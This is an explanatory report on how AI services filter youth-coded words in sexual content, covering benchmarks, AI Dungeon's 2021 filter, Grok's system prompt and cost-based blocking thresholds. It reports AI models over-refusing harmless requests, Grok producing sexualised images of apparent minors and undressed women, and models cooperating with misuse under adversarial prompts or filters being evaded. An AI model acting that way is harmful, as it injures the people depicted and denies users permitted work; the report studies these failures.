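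Here is how such a combination might work on a million prompts, of which 2,500 are violating. All the error rates are invented.

| Stage | Violating prompts flagged | Permitted prompts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: catches 95% of violations, wrongly flags 10% of permitted prompts | 2,375 | 99,750 | 2.3% |
| Judge: upholds 90% of correct flags and 5% of wrong ones | 2,138 | 4,988 | 30% |

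The judge checks about 102,000 prompts instead of a million and removes most of the wrong flags. It cannot recover the 125 violating prompts that the classifier missed, because it only receives flagged prompts. An operator should therefore set the classifier's threshold low. The calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent of the classifier's. Both are likely to make mistakes on the same prompts, such as one about a "student" with no age, so the real improvement would be smaller.

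### How the definitions differ

A test score is meaningful only if the test and the service define the category the same way. Mistral AI, which released Shieldstral, argues that no single set of safety categories is correct for every application. Published definitions vary, and they leave many difficult cases to the judgment of whoever applies them.

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry and academic association that runs shared tests of AI systems. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists the default categories for Llama Guard 4, a model that labels prompts and responses.

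| Source | What the category covers | Age limit | Fiction | Unclear age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov and colleagues | Sexual content involving minors | Not specified | No exemption | Not specified |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Responses that contain, describe or encourage the sexual abuse of a child, among other things | Under 18 | Characters may say things the chatbot itself may not | Annotators assume good intent if a text is truly ambiguous, and send cases they can't decide for review |
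| Meta | Child nudity, and content that depicts, enables, encourages or excuses child sexual abuse | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-safeguard | Whatever the operator's policy covers | Operator decides | Operator decides | Operator decides |

None of the three fixed definitions mentions adult age-play. Read literally, the MLCommons definition excludes it because both people are over 18. Meta's definition refers to "children", which also seems to exclude it, but a model learns from labelled examples as well as definitions, and Meta's page does not explain how annotators labelled such cases. Operators can rewrite Meta's descriptions, so a service could add a sentence on age-play, but would have to test whether the model followed it.

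The MLCommons rule on fiction is also less permissive than it looks. Its example is a character who encourages another to rob a bank. For child sexual exploitation, the definition forbids any description of the abuse, though it allows description of other sex crimes. An annotator would presumably follow the stricter definition, which could make even a non-graphic scene in a novel unacceptable.

The categories sometimes combine depictions of minors with other content. *ProGuard* (2025), which describes another safety model, puts them in a "sexual crimes" category with intimate images shared without consent. A model could score well in that category mainly by recognising the non-consensual images.

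OpenAI has also published policies for gpt-oss-safeguard that cover graphic sexual content and romantic roleplay. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) explains that these policies are meant to protect teenage users. They therefore offer little help in classifying a verified adult's story about two college freshmen.

### Why general safety scores miss the boundary

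Many safety tests don't require deciding whether a sexual text is about adults or a minor, which is the hard decision on a service that allows erotica.

The benchmark by Ghosh and colleagues covers both child sexual exploitation and adult sexual content, and its adult category treats pornography as unacceptable. Annotators need only decide whether a response breaks any rule, not which one. If a chatbot writes an explicit scene about a character who might be 17 or 19, annotators can mark it unacceptable without settling her age. A chatbot could therefore do very well on this test without being able to tell sexual content about minors from sexual content about adults. Testers can drop the adult category for services that permit such content, and annotators would then have to decide whether the character is a minor.

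The benchmark is also designed to find under-blocking. Its 24,000 prompts, 1,000 per category in each of two sets, are all written as if by malicious or vulnerable users. A chatbot that refused everything would give no unacceptable answers. Each test is a single prompt and response, so it cannot include a violation spread across a long roleplay.

Shieldstral's developers tested whether it can distinguish between closely related categories of harm, and report an F1 score of 91.3%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and is high only when both are high. For the test, a language model turned each harmless source text into two harmful ones from neighbouring categories. In the published example, one text describes physical violence and the other a kidnapping, and Shieldstral has to match only the first to a question about deliberate physical harm. This is harder than separating harmful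 from harmless text, but it does not measure whether Shieldstral wrongly flags permitted erotica.

### Tests of over-blocking

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests how often chatbots refuse harmless requests. It contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. The researchers attributed such refusals largely to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to particular words rather than to the request. A filter makes the same error when it blocks a question about a teen drama club for containing the word "teen".

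*XSTest* sorts its safe prompts mainly by why they look unsafe, for example because a word has two meanings or appears in a figure of speech, so it gives no separate figure for sexual content. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used language models to produce about 80,000 safe prompts that seem harmful, in ten categories, one of them sexual. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts generally refused more of the safe ones too. The sexual category does not separate prompts with youth-coded words from the rest, so a model's result for that category would not show how it handles such prompts.

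Two benchmarks from 2025 are broader. Zhang, Xu and colleagues collected about 16,000 prompts in 44 categories for *FalseReject* and found that many advanced models still refused safe requests unnecessarily. Cheng, Huang and colleagues built a similar test for image generators, *OVERT*, with 4,600 harmless prompts and 1,785 harmful ones. Both benchmarks measure refusals by complete systems, so they can't show whether an input filter, the model's training or an output filter caused an error.

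"Safe" in these benchmarks also usually means acceptable for a general assistant. The operators of an adult fiction service need to know how often it blocks explicit but permitted stories, which a general test can't measure if it leaves such stories out.

None of these benchmarks reports results for the same youth-coded word in both permitted and violating sexual contexts, but the *XSTest* approach could be adapted to do so. A tester could write pairs of requests that differ only in a detail that makes "schoolgirl" mean either a costume or a pupil. The best measure would be the share of pairs in which the filter gets both requests right. A filter that responded only to the word would treat both requests alike, so it would get half of the individual requests right but none of the pairs. The tester could also add a version of each violating request that omits the word, to check whether the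 filter still recognises the violation.

### Sexual images from neutral prompts

Reading every prompt correctly would not prevent every violation, because an image generator can add sexual content that nobody requested. Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification Bias*, gave two image generators prompts of the form "a 17 year old girl", varying the age, and used an automatic classifier to judge whether the images were sexualised.

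| Generator | Highest rate for girls | Ages with that rate |
|---|---|---|
| VQGAN-CLIP | 73% | 17 |
| Stable Diffusion | 42% | 14 and 18 |

For boys, the rate never exceeded 9% with either generator. The prompts contained no sexual words and people might use them to illustrate a school brochure, so no reasonable text filter would block them. The researchers attributed the bias to training on images and captions collected from the web, where girls and women often appear in sexualised pictures.

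The exact rates depend on the image classifier, which could have been more likely to label a picture of a girl as sexual. That is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 73% and 9%. The flagged images were not necessarily explicit or illegal, because "sexualised" can include a suggestive pose or revealing clothes.

Both generators are old, so their rates should not be applied to current ones. OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Images used rule-breaking prompts, so they don't measure how often an ordinary request for a picture of a teenage girl goes wrong. To measure that, a tester would have to run many innocent prompts and inspect the images. Checks on finished images could probably deal with part of the problem, as they did in OpenAI's tests.

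### What testers may lawfully do

Repeating the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues could be a crime. If a generator produced an indecent, realistic image of a 14-year-old from a neutral prompt, the tester would have made an illegal image. UK law covers AI-generated material as well as photographs.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 also creates an offence covering image generators optimised to produce child sexual abuse material. According to the UK government, anyone who adapts, possesses, supplies or offers to supply one can face up to five years in prison. The government says the offence is not aimed at developers whose ordinary models other people misuse.

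Under the Act's testing defence, ministers can permit relevant organisations to possess these generators for an appropriate purpose, such as finding out what the generators can do. The IWF (2026) welcomed the change and offered to help with independent audits before and after a model's release. A university team that started testing without permission could not use the defence.

Testing text filters poses a smaller legal problem, because a tester can check whether a filter blocks a prompt without producing an image. Full stories carry more risk because of English law on obscene publications and the laws on written material in New South Wales and Canada. An international team might be unable to share a test set that one of its members could lawfully hold.

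There are other reasons to keep test material private. Markov and colleagues could not release the test data from OpenAI's traffic because of privacy and legal restrictions. Publishing violating prompts with each filter's result would also help people evade the filters. Developers could also train their filters on the published prompts, which would raise test scores without necessarily improving the filters' performance on other prompts.

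Ghosh and colleagues describe a partial solution. MLCommons publishes a tenth of its practice prompts, offers the rest on request and keeps the official set secret. It also conceals the details of the models used to judge the responses, so that developers can't use them as a filter to get a perfect grade. Outsiders have to trust MLCommons, but developers no longer grade their own systems. Input filters could be tested the same way. An authorised body would hold the paired prompts, run each company's filter on them and publish the two error rates without the prompts. For now, the figures for Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard come from the organisations that built them.

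## What happened when services filtered or allowed these words

The best-documented attempt to filter youth-coded words on a service that allowed sexual fiction was in 2021, on the text game AI Dungeon. The filter blocked innocent stories and missed some violating ones, and some players lost their accounts over text they had not written. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, later took nearly the opposite approach with its chatbot Grok, telling it not to assume that "teenage" or "girl" means someone under age. Neither company has published how often its approach goes wrong.

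### AI Dungeon before the filter

Latitude, a startup in Utah, launched AI Dungeon in December 2019. A player types an action or a line of dialogue, and a language model writes what happens next. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that some players soon valued the game's fluency with sexual content, while others complained that it raised sexual themes unprompted. Players also noticed from the early months that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes.

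Latitude's first filters worked on individual words. An optional "safe mode" removed the model's suggestions if they contained certain words, but some players found that this improved the erotic writing, because the model used more analogies and euphemisms. For a time Latitude also tried automatically replacing "rape" with "respect", but neither measure changed what a scene was about.

In July 2020 the game began using GPT-3, then OpenAI's most powerful language model. OpenAI required most of its customers to filter out profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but exempted Latitude.

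The two companies give different accounts of who approached whom. OpenAI told Wired that a new monitoring system had revealed players typing words that led the game to generate stories about sexual encounters involving children, and that it asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude writes in *OpenAI and Filters* that it learned in early 2021 that players were publishing such stories, and that it approached OpenAI. OpenAI changed its content policy to ban such stories, and Latitude agreed with the ban.

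Latitude had very little time to either write its own filter or adopt OpenAI's, which also excluded sex and fantasy violence. It believed OpenAI might otherwise shut the game down, so it chose to write its own.

### The filter of April 2021

On 26 April 2021, Latitude turned the filter on without telling players, Utah Business reported. Some players' sexual stories stopped with the message "The AI doesn't know what to say", and the players had to guess why. The next day Latitude explained that it was testing a system to prevent sexual or suggestive content involving minors, including fantasy content that sexualised "those who appear to be minors". That wording could cover an adult character presented as childlike, which is much harder to recognise than a stated age of 12.

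The best-known mistake was the flag on an "8-year-old laptop", which had an obvious cause, but others were harder to explain. In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, one player said the filter had flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle just after a swear word. In another of this player's stories, the main character was a mother, and the game could not mention her children at all. It blocked her from hugging them goodbye before work.

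Players also posted screenshots of stories that the filter should have stopped but didn't. Nick Walton, Latitude's chief executive, told Vice that the wrongly flagged stories were errors and that the company was working on a way for players to report them.

It isn't clear exactly how the filter worked. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* calls it a blocklist, while Latitude referred at the time to a "model" that flagged content. Flagging the laptop and the hugged children would be typical of a blocklist, but a poorly trained classifier could make the same errors.

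The traffic was difficult to filter. A player who had found a security flaw downloaded several hundred thousand adventures and analysed 188,000 of them. About 31% contained words suggesting sexually explicit content. That figure comes from a keyword count, so it will include some innocent stories and miss some explicit ones. But if it is roughly right, rules that combine a sexual word with a child word would have worked much less well in the game than on eDonkey.

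No one outside Latitude can calculate the filter's error rates. According to OpenAI's website, the game had more than 20,000 players a day, but Latitude did not publish how many stories it flagged, how many flags were wrong or how many players it banned. Players' screenshots are not a representative sample. A player might post a blocked story about a laptop because it was funny, but players had nothing to report when the filter correctly allowed a story and good reason to keep quiet when it missed a violation. The complaints therefore show which mistakes the filter could make but not how common they were, and they probably make over-blocking look more common relative to under-blocking than it was.

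### Human review and wrongful bans

Many players objected more to people reading their stories than to the blocking. Latitude said it reviewed flagged stories to improve the system, enforce its rules and comply with the law. The reviewer would stop reading if a flag looked wrong, but might also go through the player's other stories if it looked right. Walton said people looked at stories only in "very few cases".

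Most objectors accepted moderation of public stories but had thought of their own as private. One player, who claimed to have written over a million words with the game, told Wired that the community felt betrayed. The security flaw made things worse because, until Latitude fixed it, an outsider could read every story in the game, many of them sexual.

Some affected players had used the game for more than entertainment. A man told Vice that he wrote about BDSM in the game because his wife did not want to explore it and he would not be unfaithful to her. Another player had used it to work through experiences of sexual assault in childhood. The player said that being able to pause or edit a scene made the game feel safe, and that the new rules did not feel designed to protect victims. Even a careful filter might flag such a story, because it can contain both a child and sexual violence, and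 under Latitude's procedure a stranger might then read it.

The first version of the filter could also ban players automatically. Latitude later admitted that it had banned some players by mistake and that many were not to blame for the content that got them into trouble. Players had found unsafe material in the data Latitude used to adapt the model to its game. Latitude removed it and trained a new model, then found that OpenAI's underlying model had also learned from unsafe data. The game kept producing violating text in players' stories, and Latitude banned some players for content they had not written. A service can avoid that mistake only by recording which passages came from the user and which from the model before it decides on a penalty.

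Latitude also lost goodwill. The game's Google Play Store rating fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6, and more than 6,000 people joined the Discord server of NovelAI, a rival that had not yet released a test version, in a few days. The rating is a poor measure of filter errors because angry players were deliberately driving it down, and they were protesting about privacy as well as blocked stories. The people who joined NovelAI's server also would not necessarily pay for its product.

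### How Latitude changed the design

In August 2021 Latitude ended manual moderation and announced a new arrangement with OpenAI. When a player's input triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would send it to one of Latitude's own models instead of blocking the player. The reply might be slower and weaker, but the player could keep playing. False flags would therefore disrupt players much less, though the filter itself was no more accurate. Prompts that did break the rules would also go to Latitude's model, so the company still needed its own way to catch them.

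Latitude has since changed its main AI provider. It says it encrypts stories and that no human moderates unpublished ones. It also says players now rarely have trouble with the filters, but gives no figures.

Latitude's *What are the AI Safety Settings?* says players now choose between Safe, Moderate and Mature settings. They must confirm that they are at least 18 to use Mature, which does not limit mature, violent or triggering content. A filter for sexual content involving minors still applies. When it triggers, the player sees a message that the game does not support the story's content. Latitude acknowledges that the filter "is not always 100% accurate", and players who think it has made a mistake can press a button that sends the story for anonymous review and lets them continue immediately.

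The filter therefore works more like a warning than a block. A parent writing about children loses a few seconds, and Latitude can learn from the possible false positives. But a player whose story does sexualise a child can press the same button. Latitude does not explain what happens if the review confirms the flag, and an anonymous review would make it hard to act against the account. The disputed stories are also a biased sample for measuring the filter's errors, because they leave out flags that players didn't dispute and stories that the filter missed.

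Sometimes the game's text contains a refusal to continue. Latitude tells players that these refusals come from the underlying model, not its filter, and that trying again usually works. Complaints about "the filter" may therefore include some of the model's refusals.

### xAI's instruction to Grok

A chatbot's system prompt is a set of instructions from its developer that it receives with every user message. xAI publishes some of Grok's system prompts. An unofficial copy of Grok 4's safety instructions, last updated in December 2025, includes the line that "teenage" or "girl" "does not necessarily imply underage". The line is one of two examples under a general instruction to assume good intent and avoid worst-case assumptions without evidence. The other is that AI-generated invoices are not necessarily fraudulent.

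The rules around the line matter to its meaning. Grok should:

- decline a query only if it shows clear intent to do something on a list of disallowed activities;
- answer queries without such intent, including hypothetical stories;
- treat users as adults and not lecture them about edgy requests;
- place no restrictions on fictional sexual content about adults, even with dark or violent themes; and
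- never help to create child sexual abuse material, "including any fictional depictions".

xAI did not permit sexual content about minors with this line. The ban is as explicit as OpenAI's, and it covers fiction. The line concerns what Grok should presume when a prompt uses one of the two words and gives no age.

There is a reasonable case for the instruction. The statement is literally true, because 18- and 19-year-olds are teenagers and people often call adult women girls. A model that treated either word as proof of a violation would refuse a lot of permitted erotica, given how adult sites use "teen". The instruction rules out only an assumption made without evidence, so Grok could still refuse because of a school year or a childish way of speaking. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives a similar reason for the company's general approach, describing a policy of refusing requests with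 a clear intent to break the law "without over-refusing sensitive or controversial queries".

The case against the line is that most teenagers are minors and that it works together with the requirement of clear intent. Someone who asks for a sexual story about a "teenage" character, with no other detail, has not clearly asked for a minor, so the instructions give Grok a reason to write it. They could have told the model to ask for an age or to make the character plainly an adult, but they don't.

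Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, argues that by defining the words this way, xAI may have made Grok more likely to treat its warnings about child abuse material as irrelevant to prompts that contain those words. He also suggests that mentioning "teenage" and "girl" next to "underage" could draw the model's attention to the association it is supposed to ignore. He did not test either hypothesis. He describes the line defining the words as guidance for generating images, but in pre63's copy it applies to queries in general.

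Three months before the images that caused the scandal, Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, told Business Insider (2025) that a company will have more grey areas to police if it doesn't "draw a hard line at anything unpleasant". xAI has this problem because it allows explicit content about adults.

### The images that followed

In late December 2025, Grok began granting large numbers of requests to alter pictures people had posted on the social network X. Many users asked it to undress women. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that Grok had also created and published images of minors in minimal clothing, apparently violating xAI's acceptable use policy. The images were later taken down.

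Fortune (2026) reported that AI Forensics, a non-profit, examined 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. About 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, including 30 images (0.15% of the sample) of young or very young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) cites a larger estimate of 3 million sexualised images, 23,000 of them (about 0.8%) of children. The 0.15% and 0.8% figures aren't comparable, because AI Forensics counted all kinds of images and the larger estimate covers only sexualised ones. Neither is an error rate for Grok's safeguards, since neither count includes requests that Grok refused.

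The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* quotes Musk as saying that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" and that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal. His denial concerns nudity, while the images described by Bloomberg Law and AI Forensics showed minors, or people who looked very young, in little or transparent clothing, so both accounts could be accurate. Posts in which Grok seemed to apologise do not settle the matter because, as Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* points out, text generated by a chatbot is not an admission by the company.

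No public evidence shows that the instruction about "teenage" and "girl" caused any of these images, although the timing is consistent with that.

Many of the requests did not need either word. Fortune gives the example of a user asking Grok to put "her" in a transparent bikini. In such a case the person's age comes from the photograph, so an instruction about how to interpret "teenage" would not apply, and it would matter much more whether Grok recognised a child in the picture.

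It is also unclear which instructions applied. xAI publishes separate prompts for the Grok assistant and for the Grok account on X, and its published prompts have not always matched the ones in use. After Grok posted antisemitic remarks in July 2025, the company blamed a passage in the system prompt. The programmer Simon Willison could not find that passage in the history of the published prompts, and noted that xAI updated them by hand.

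Even the correct system prompt would not show how Grok behaved. *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) argues that system prompts are evidence of what a developer intends, and that the same instruction can have different effects depending on the model, the task and the other safeguards. Pfefferkorn told PBS that she could not see Grok's internal safety systems. A researcher with access could measure the line's effect fairly directly by running the same user prompts with and without it in the system prompt and comparing how often each version produced violating content.

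### What xAI has measured and changed

xAI does have other safeguards. The Grok 4.1 card, published about a month before the scandal, mentions an input filter for child sexual abuse material, alongside filters for weapons and self-harm. For biology and chemistry, xAI reports how many restricted requests the filter missed.

| Requests | Missed | Missed when disguised by an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted biology | 3% | 20% |
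| Restricted chemistry | 0% | 12% |

It gives no such figures for child abuse material. The biology and chemistry results can't substitute for them, but they suggest how much worse an input filter can perform once users try to get around it.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) appeared in April 2026, after the scandal, and keeps the "clear intent" policy. Grok 4.20 answered almost none of several thousand prompts that broke xAI's rules. The result combines every type of violation, so it could hide a weakness in one of them. The tests also concern the language model, which produces text and calls on a separate tool to make images.

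In an automated audit described in the same card, testers replaced the system prompt with one that encouraged misuse. Grok 4.20 then cooperated with misuse in 32% of cases, compared with 20% for Grok 4.1. xAI attributes the increase to the newer model being better at following its system prompt. If so, the wording of a line such as the one about "teenage" could have more influence on newer models than on older ones.

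Pfefferkorn told PBS that xAI seemed to have been gradually adding safeguards under regulatory and public pressure. It is harder to tell whether xAI changed the line itself. As of September 2026, xAI had last updated its public collection of Grok prompts on 18 November 2025, before the scandal, but it may have revised the live instructions without publishing the new version.

### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's Model Spec contains general advice that can apply to ambiguous requests. In a passage on misunderstood tasks, OpenAI writes that a model should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask a clarifying question where appropriate. OpenAI has not published a presumption about particular words like the one xAI gave Grok.

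When a user requests a romance about a "teenage" couple, the obvious response is to ask how old the characters are. This delays honest users by only one message, but dishonest users learn to answer "18" regardless of the age they have in mind.

| Service | An ambiguous youth-coded word | After a flag or refusal |
|---|---|---|
| AI Dungeon, April 2021 | Could be enough to block a story | Staff might read the story; some automatic bans |
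| AI Dungeon, present design | No published rule | The player can continue, and the story goes for anonymous review |
| Grok | Does not by itself imply a minor | Refusal if the intent is clear |
| OpenAI | No published rule; the model may ask | Possible human review, a ban and, in some cases, a report to the authorities |

OpenAI has described other tactics besides coaxing a model into writing fiction about minors. Some people ask directly for abuse images. Others upload existing abuse material and ask ChatGPT to describe it in detail, or upload it as part of a sexual roleplay.

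OpenAI compares uploaded files with known abuse images and uses a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, to find new ones. It can therefore recognise this material whatever the user types with it. For a purely written story, it has to rely on the words and their context. The company admits that even the most advanced systems "aren't foolproof", but it doesn't say how many people have tried to obtain such fiction, how many succeeded or how many it banned by mistake.

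OpenAI also has a procedure for companies in Latitude's position. If someone uses another developer's app to try to create or upload abuse or exploitation material, OpenAI tells the developer and gives it a chance to ban that user. If violations persist and the developer doesn't deal with them, OpenAI bans the developer. This is more orderly than the choice Latitude described in 2021, but a small company still has a strong reason to over-block, since losing access to the model could end its business.

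### Search warnings on pornography sites

For about 18 months from March 2022, Pornhub showed a warning to UK visitors who searched for a term on its list of words associated with child abuse material. The site displayed no videos and told them that such material was illegal. In many cases, a chatbot called reThink also appeared and offered confidential help from Stop It Now, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's helpline.

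Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues at the University of Tasmania evaluated the trial in 2024. Searches for the listed terms fell during the trial. In 82% of the sessions that triggered a warning, the user did not make another such search. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 1,656 requests for more information (roughly one per 1,700 appearances), 490 visits to the Stop It Now website and about 68 calls or online chats with the helpline (roughly one per 41,000 appearances).

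These results are encouraging, but they don't show how many people the warning deterred. Every UK visitor who entered a listed term could see the warning, so there was no comparison group. Some people may have given up, and others may have switched to an unlisted word or another site. The evaluation also counts every match with the list as an attempt to find abuse material, which would be wrong for anyone looking for videos of adults in costume.

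An earlier randomised trial by Prichard, Wortley and colleagues did have a comparison group. The researchers advertised a fake "barely legal" pornography website to Australian men aged 18 to 30, who did not know they were in a study. Some of those who tried to enter went straight to the site's entry page, while others first saw a warning. Men who saw a warning were less likely to continue, and warnings about possible illegality had the strongest effect.

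The trial is good evidence that a short message can change behaviour. But the site advertised a genre labelled as having adult performers, so the trial measured how well warnings put people off material that could be legal. Its authors could only infer that warnings would also put people off abuse material. An operator that attaches the same warning to searches for "teen" or "barely legal" would probably lose many lawful searches too.

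### Word bans and payment rules

Performers who sell their own videos and subscriptions also face word filters. OnlyFans, for example, restricts certain words in captions and messages. Performers share lists of words to avoid, but these are unofficial, so they can't establish what the site blocks today or how often it blocks something by mistake. A 30-year-old woman selling a video in which she wears a school uniform may have to leave out the word her customers would search for, or risk losing the listing. Nobody seems to have measured how much income performers lose this way.

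Card networks are one reason for such filters. Since October 2021, Mastercard has required the banks that serve adult sites to ensure that the sites verify the age and identity of everyone shown, review material before publication and deal with complaints promptly. Its rules also cover marketing and search terms that suggest a site contains child abuse material. A video's title can therefore cause trouble for a site even when the site has verified that everyone shown is an adult, which gives it a reason to ban certain words.

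The wider effect of financial restrictions on legal sex work is better documented. In a 2023 survey by the Free Speech Coalition, the American adult industry's trade association, nearly two-thirds of respondents said they had lost a bank account or another financial service because of their work. People who have had trouble with a bank are more likely to answer such a survey, and the losses may have been unrelated to youth-coded words. Also in 2023, the American Civil Liberties Union complained to the Federal Trade Commission that Mastercard's policy was harming lawful adult businesses and performers.

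The dispute reached video games in July 2025. Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, had urged payment companies to stop serving shops that sold games with themes of rape, incest and child abuse. Valve, which runs the game shop Steam, banned content that might violate the standards of its payment processors and banks. It removed many adult games, a large share of which had incest themes. Itch.io, a site used by small independent developers, hid all its adult content from search and browsing during a review. It began restoring free adult games about a week later.

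The companies disagreed about who was responsible. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions on game sites. Valve replied that its payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule against sales that could damage the brand. That rule lists the sexual exploitation of a minor as an example of patently offensive material. Processors have to judge where the rule applies, and a cautious one may apply it much more broadly than Mastercard intended.

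Itch.io then published a list of prohibited themes that included "barely legal" alongside underage content. Read literally, this bans a game because its characters have only just become adults. Itch.io's original action had hidden everything that developers marked as adult, regardless of the words they used, so even a game about a couple in their forties disappeared from search results.

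## Weighing blocked legal content against missed violations

When a filter can't tell whether a prompt is violating, its operator has to decide which mistake it would rather make. Let *p* be the probability that the prompt is violating, C_b the cost of over-blocking and C_m the cost of a miss. Allowing the prompt has an expected cost of *p* × C_m, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_b. Blocking is cheaper when

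*p* > C_b / (C_b + C_m).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule for classifiers in general, and *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) applies it to content moderation. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. It is 9% at a ratio of 10 to 1 and 0.1% at 1,000 to 1.

A 1% threshold means blocking many prompts that are almost certainly innocent. That can still be sensible, just as it can be rational, in Elkan's example, for a bank to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a wrong block, even the invented keyword list, which was right about only 3.6% of its flags, would be better than no filter. It would be worse than no filter if a miss were less than about 27 times as bad.

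The rule also applies to single words. Suppose again that 0.25% of prompts are violating and the ratio is 100 to 1. Blocking every prompt that contains a given word is then worthwhile only if the word is at least four times as common in violating prompts as in permitted ones. If "teen" appeared in 7.7% of permitted prompts, as it did in the pornography titles that Vera-Gray and colleagues collected, it would have to appear in about 31% of violating prompts for blocking it to be worthwhile. Nobody has published how often violating prompts contain the word.

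### Scores and probabilities

A classifier's score is often a poor estimate of *p*. Developers tend to train classifiers on data with far more violations than real traffic contains, which makes the scores too high. Elkan gives a correction. If half the training examples were violating, *s* is the score and *b* is the base rate in real traffic, then

*p* = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *s*)).

With a base rate of 0.25%, a score of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of about 1%. Even this high score only just justifies a block when a missed violation is weighted 100 times as heavily as a blocked legal prompt. The conversion from score to probability assumes that violating prompts look the same in training and in use, and that only their share differs.

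Some models also give badly inflated probabilities for other reasons. Yadav tested a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, using 142,658 online comments, each labeled with the share of human raters who had called it toxic. For comments the model rated 97% likely to be toxic, an average of only 49% of raters agreed. Recalibrating the scores cut the average gap on ordinary traffic from 33 percentage points to 13. The test concerned toxicity, so the numbers don't apply to sexual content about minors, but an error of even two or three points would make a 1% threshold unreliable.

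### Where the cost ratio comes from

Nobody has measured the 100-to-1 ratio, and it's hard to see how anyone could. Yadav calls the right threshold a contested value judgment, but some ways of choosing it are worse than others.

Elkan warns against measuring two costs from different starting points, and shows that a set of loan costs published with a well-known dataset is inconsistent for this reason. It is easy to make the same mistake here by counting a wrong block as one lost story and a miss as the whole harm of child abuse. C_m should include only the harm that allowing this prompt adds. If the writer of a blocked story can change one word and carry on, C_b is only the effort of changing it.

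Both costs also vary from prompt to prompt, and an operator that uses one threshold for everything ignores this. A fifteen-year-old who can't get an answer about contraception loses more than an adult who can't get an erotic story. If blocking the question is ten times as bad as blocking the story, the threshold for blocking it rises from 1% to 9%. A realistic image of a child may well do more harm than a paragraph of text, which would justify a lower threshold for image generators.

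### The objection from a fixed prohibition

Many people would refuse to put a number on C_m because they believe a service must never produce sexual content about minors, whatever the inconvenience to other users. OpenAI's rules take this form, since they allow no exception for fiction or user-supplied text.

In the formula, a ban that nothing can outweigh makes C_m infinite. The threshold then falls to zero, and the service must block every prompt that has any chance of being violating. Every prompt has some chance, because even a story about two forty-year-olds could turn out to include a child, so no company that allows adult erotica could follow this rule.

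The prohibition settles what a service should do once it knows that a prompt asks for sexual content about a minor. It also means an operator cannot defend a violating story by pointing to the money it earned or the pleasure it gave. But someone still has to decide how likely a violation must be before the service treats the prompt as one.

A defender of the prohibition could set a limit on misses instead of weighting them against wrong blocks. A company could require its filter to miss no more than 5% of violating prompts, then reduce over-blocking as far as it can within that limit. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) treats human review similarly, fixing a review budget and finding the best thresholds within it. A limit may be easier for a company to discuss, but it doesn't avoid the trade-off, because every threshold implies a ratio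 between how bad a miss is and how bad a wrong block is. A company that blocks any prompt with at least a 5% chance of being a violation is implicitly treating a miss as 19 times as bad as a wrong block.

More information would resolve some of the uncertainty. If a prompt mentions a "student" without giving an age, the user can supply one. But two people can read all of a story about an 18-year-old who behaves like a toddler and still disagree about whether she is a fictional minor. Yadav similarly argues that if half the raters call a comment toxic, the split may reflect a disagreement about values rather than a 50% chance of a verifiable error. A probability threshold is suitable when the age is missing, but the company has to decide what its rule means for the childlike adult.

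### Four policies

The simplest policy is to block youth-coded words in any sexual context. Its supporters want a rule that users can predict, moderators can apply quickly and nobody can argue with. They also think it barely restricts honest users, since someone who can't write "schoolgirl" can write "a woman in a uniform" and get much the same story. Anyone who thinks, like Vera-Gray and colleagues, that much of the genre depends on the idea of someone under age may see no harm in losing it.

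If honest users can easily replace a blocked word, dishonest users can too, so the policy would remove the word without stopping many of the requests. It would also block a survivor of abuse who wants to write about what happened at school and has no other word for it.

A second policy treats a character as an adult if the author says she is one. Supporters argue that a fictional character has no age except the one her author gives her, so a service has no good reason to overrule it. They also worry that a service judging characters by build, voice or interests may decide that some adult women, including some with disabilities, are too small or too childish to appear in erotica. They add that relying on the stated age lets authors know in advance what the service will allow.

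Users can easily type "18", so once they learn that the filter accepts a stated age, that age will no longer help separate permitted prompts from violating ones. The policy also allows a text that describes a child in every respect except the stated age, which is roughly how the Sydney magistrate saw Mastrosa's novel.

Some people would judge the whole description by what a reader imagines. If the speech, setting and behaviour all suggest a child, they think the text sexualises a child even if it says the character is 18. Judging the whole description also makes it possible to catch a violating prompt that contains no youth-coded word, and to tell an adult in a costume from a child.

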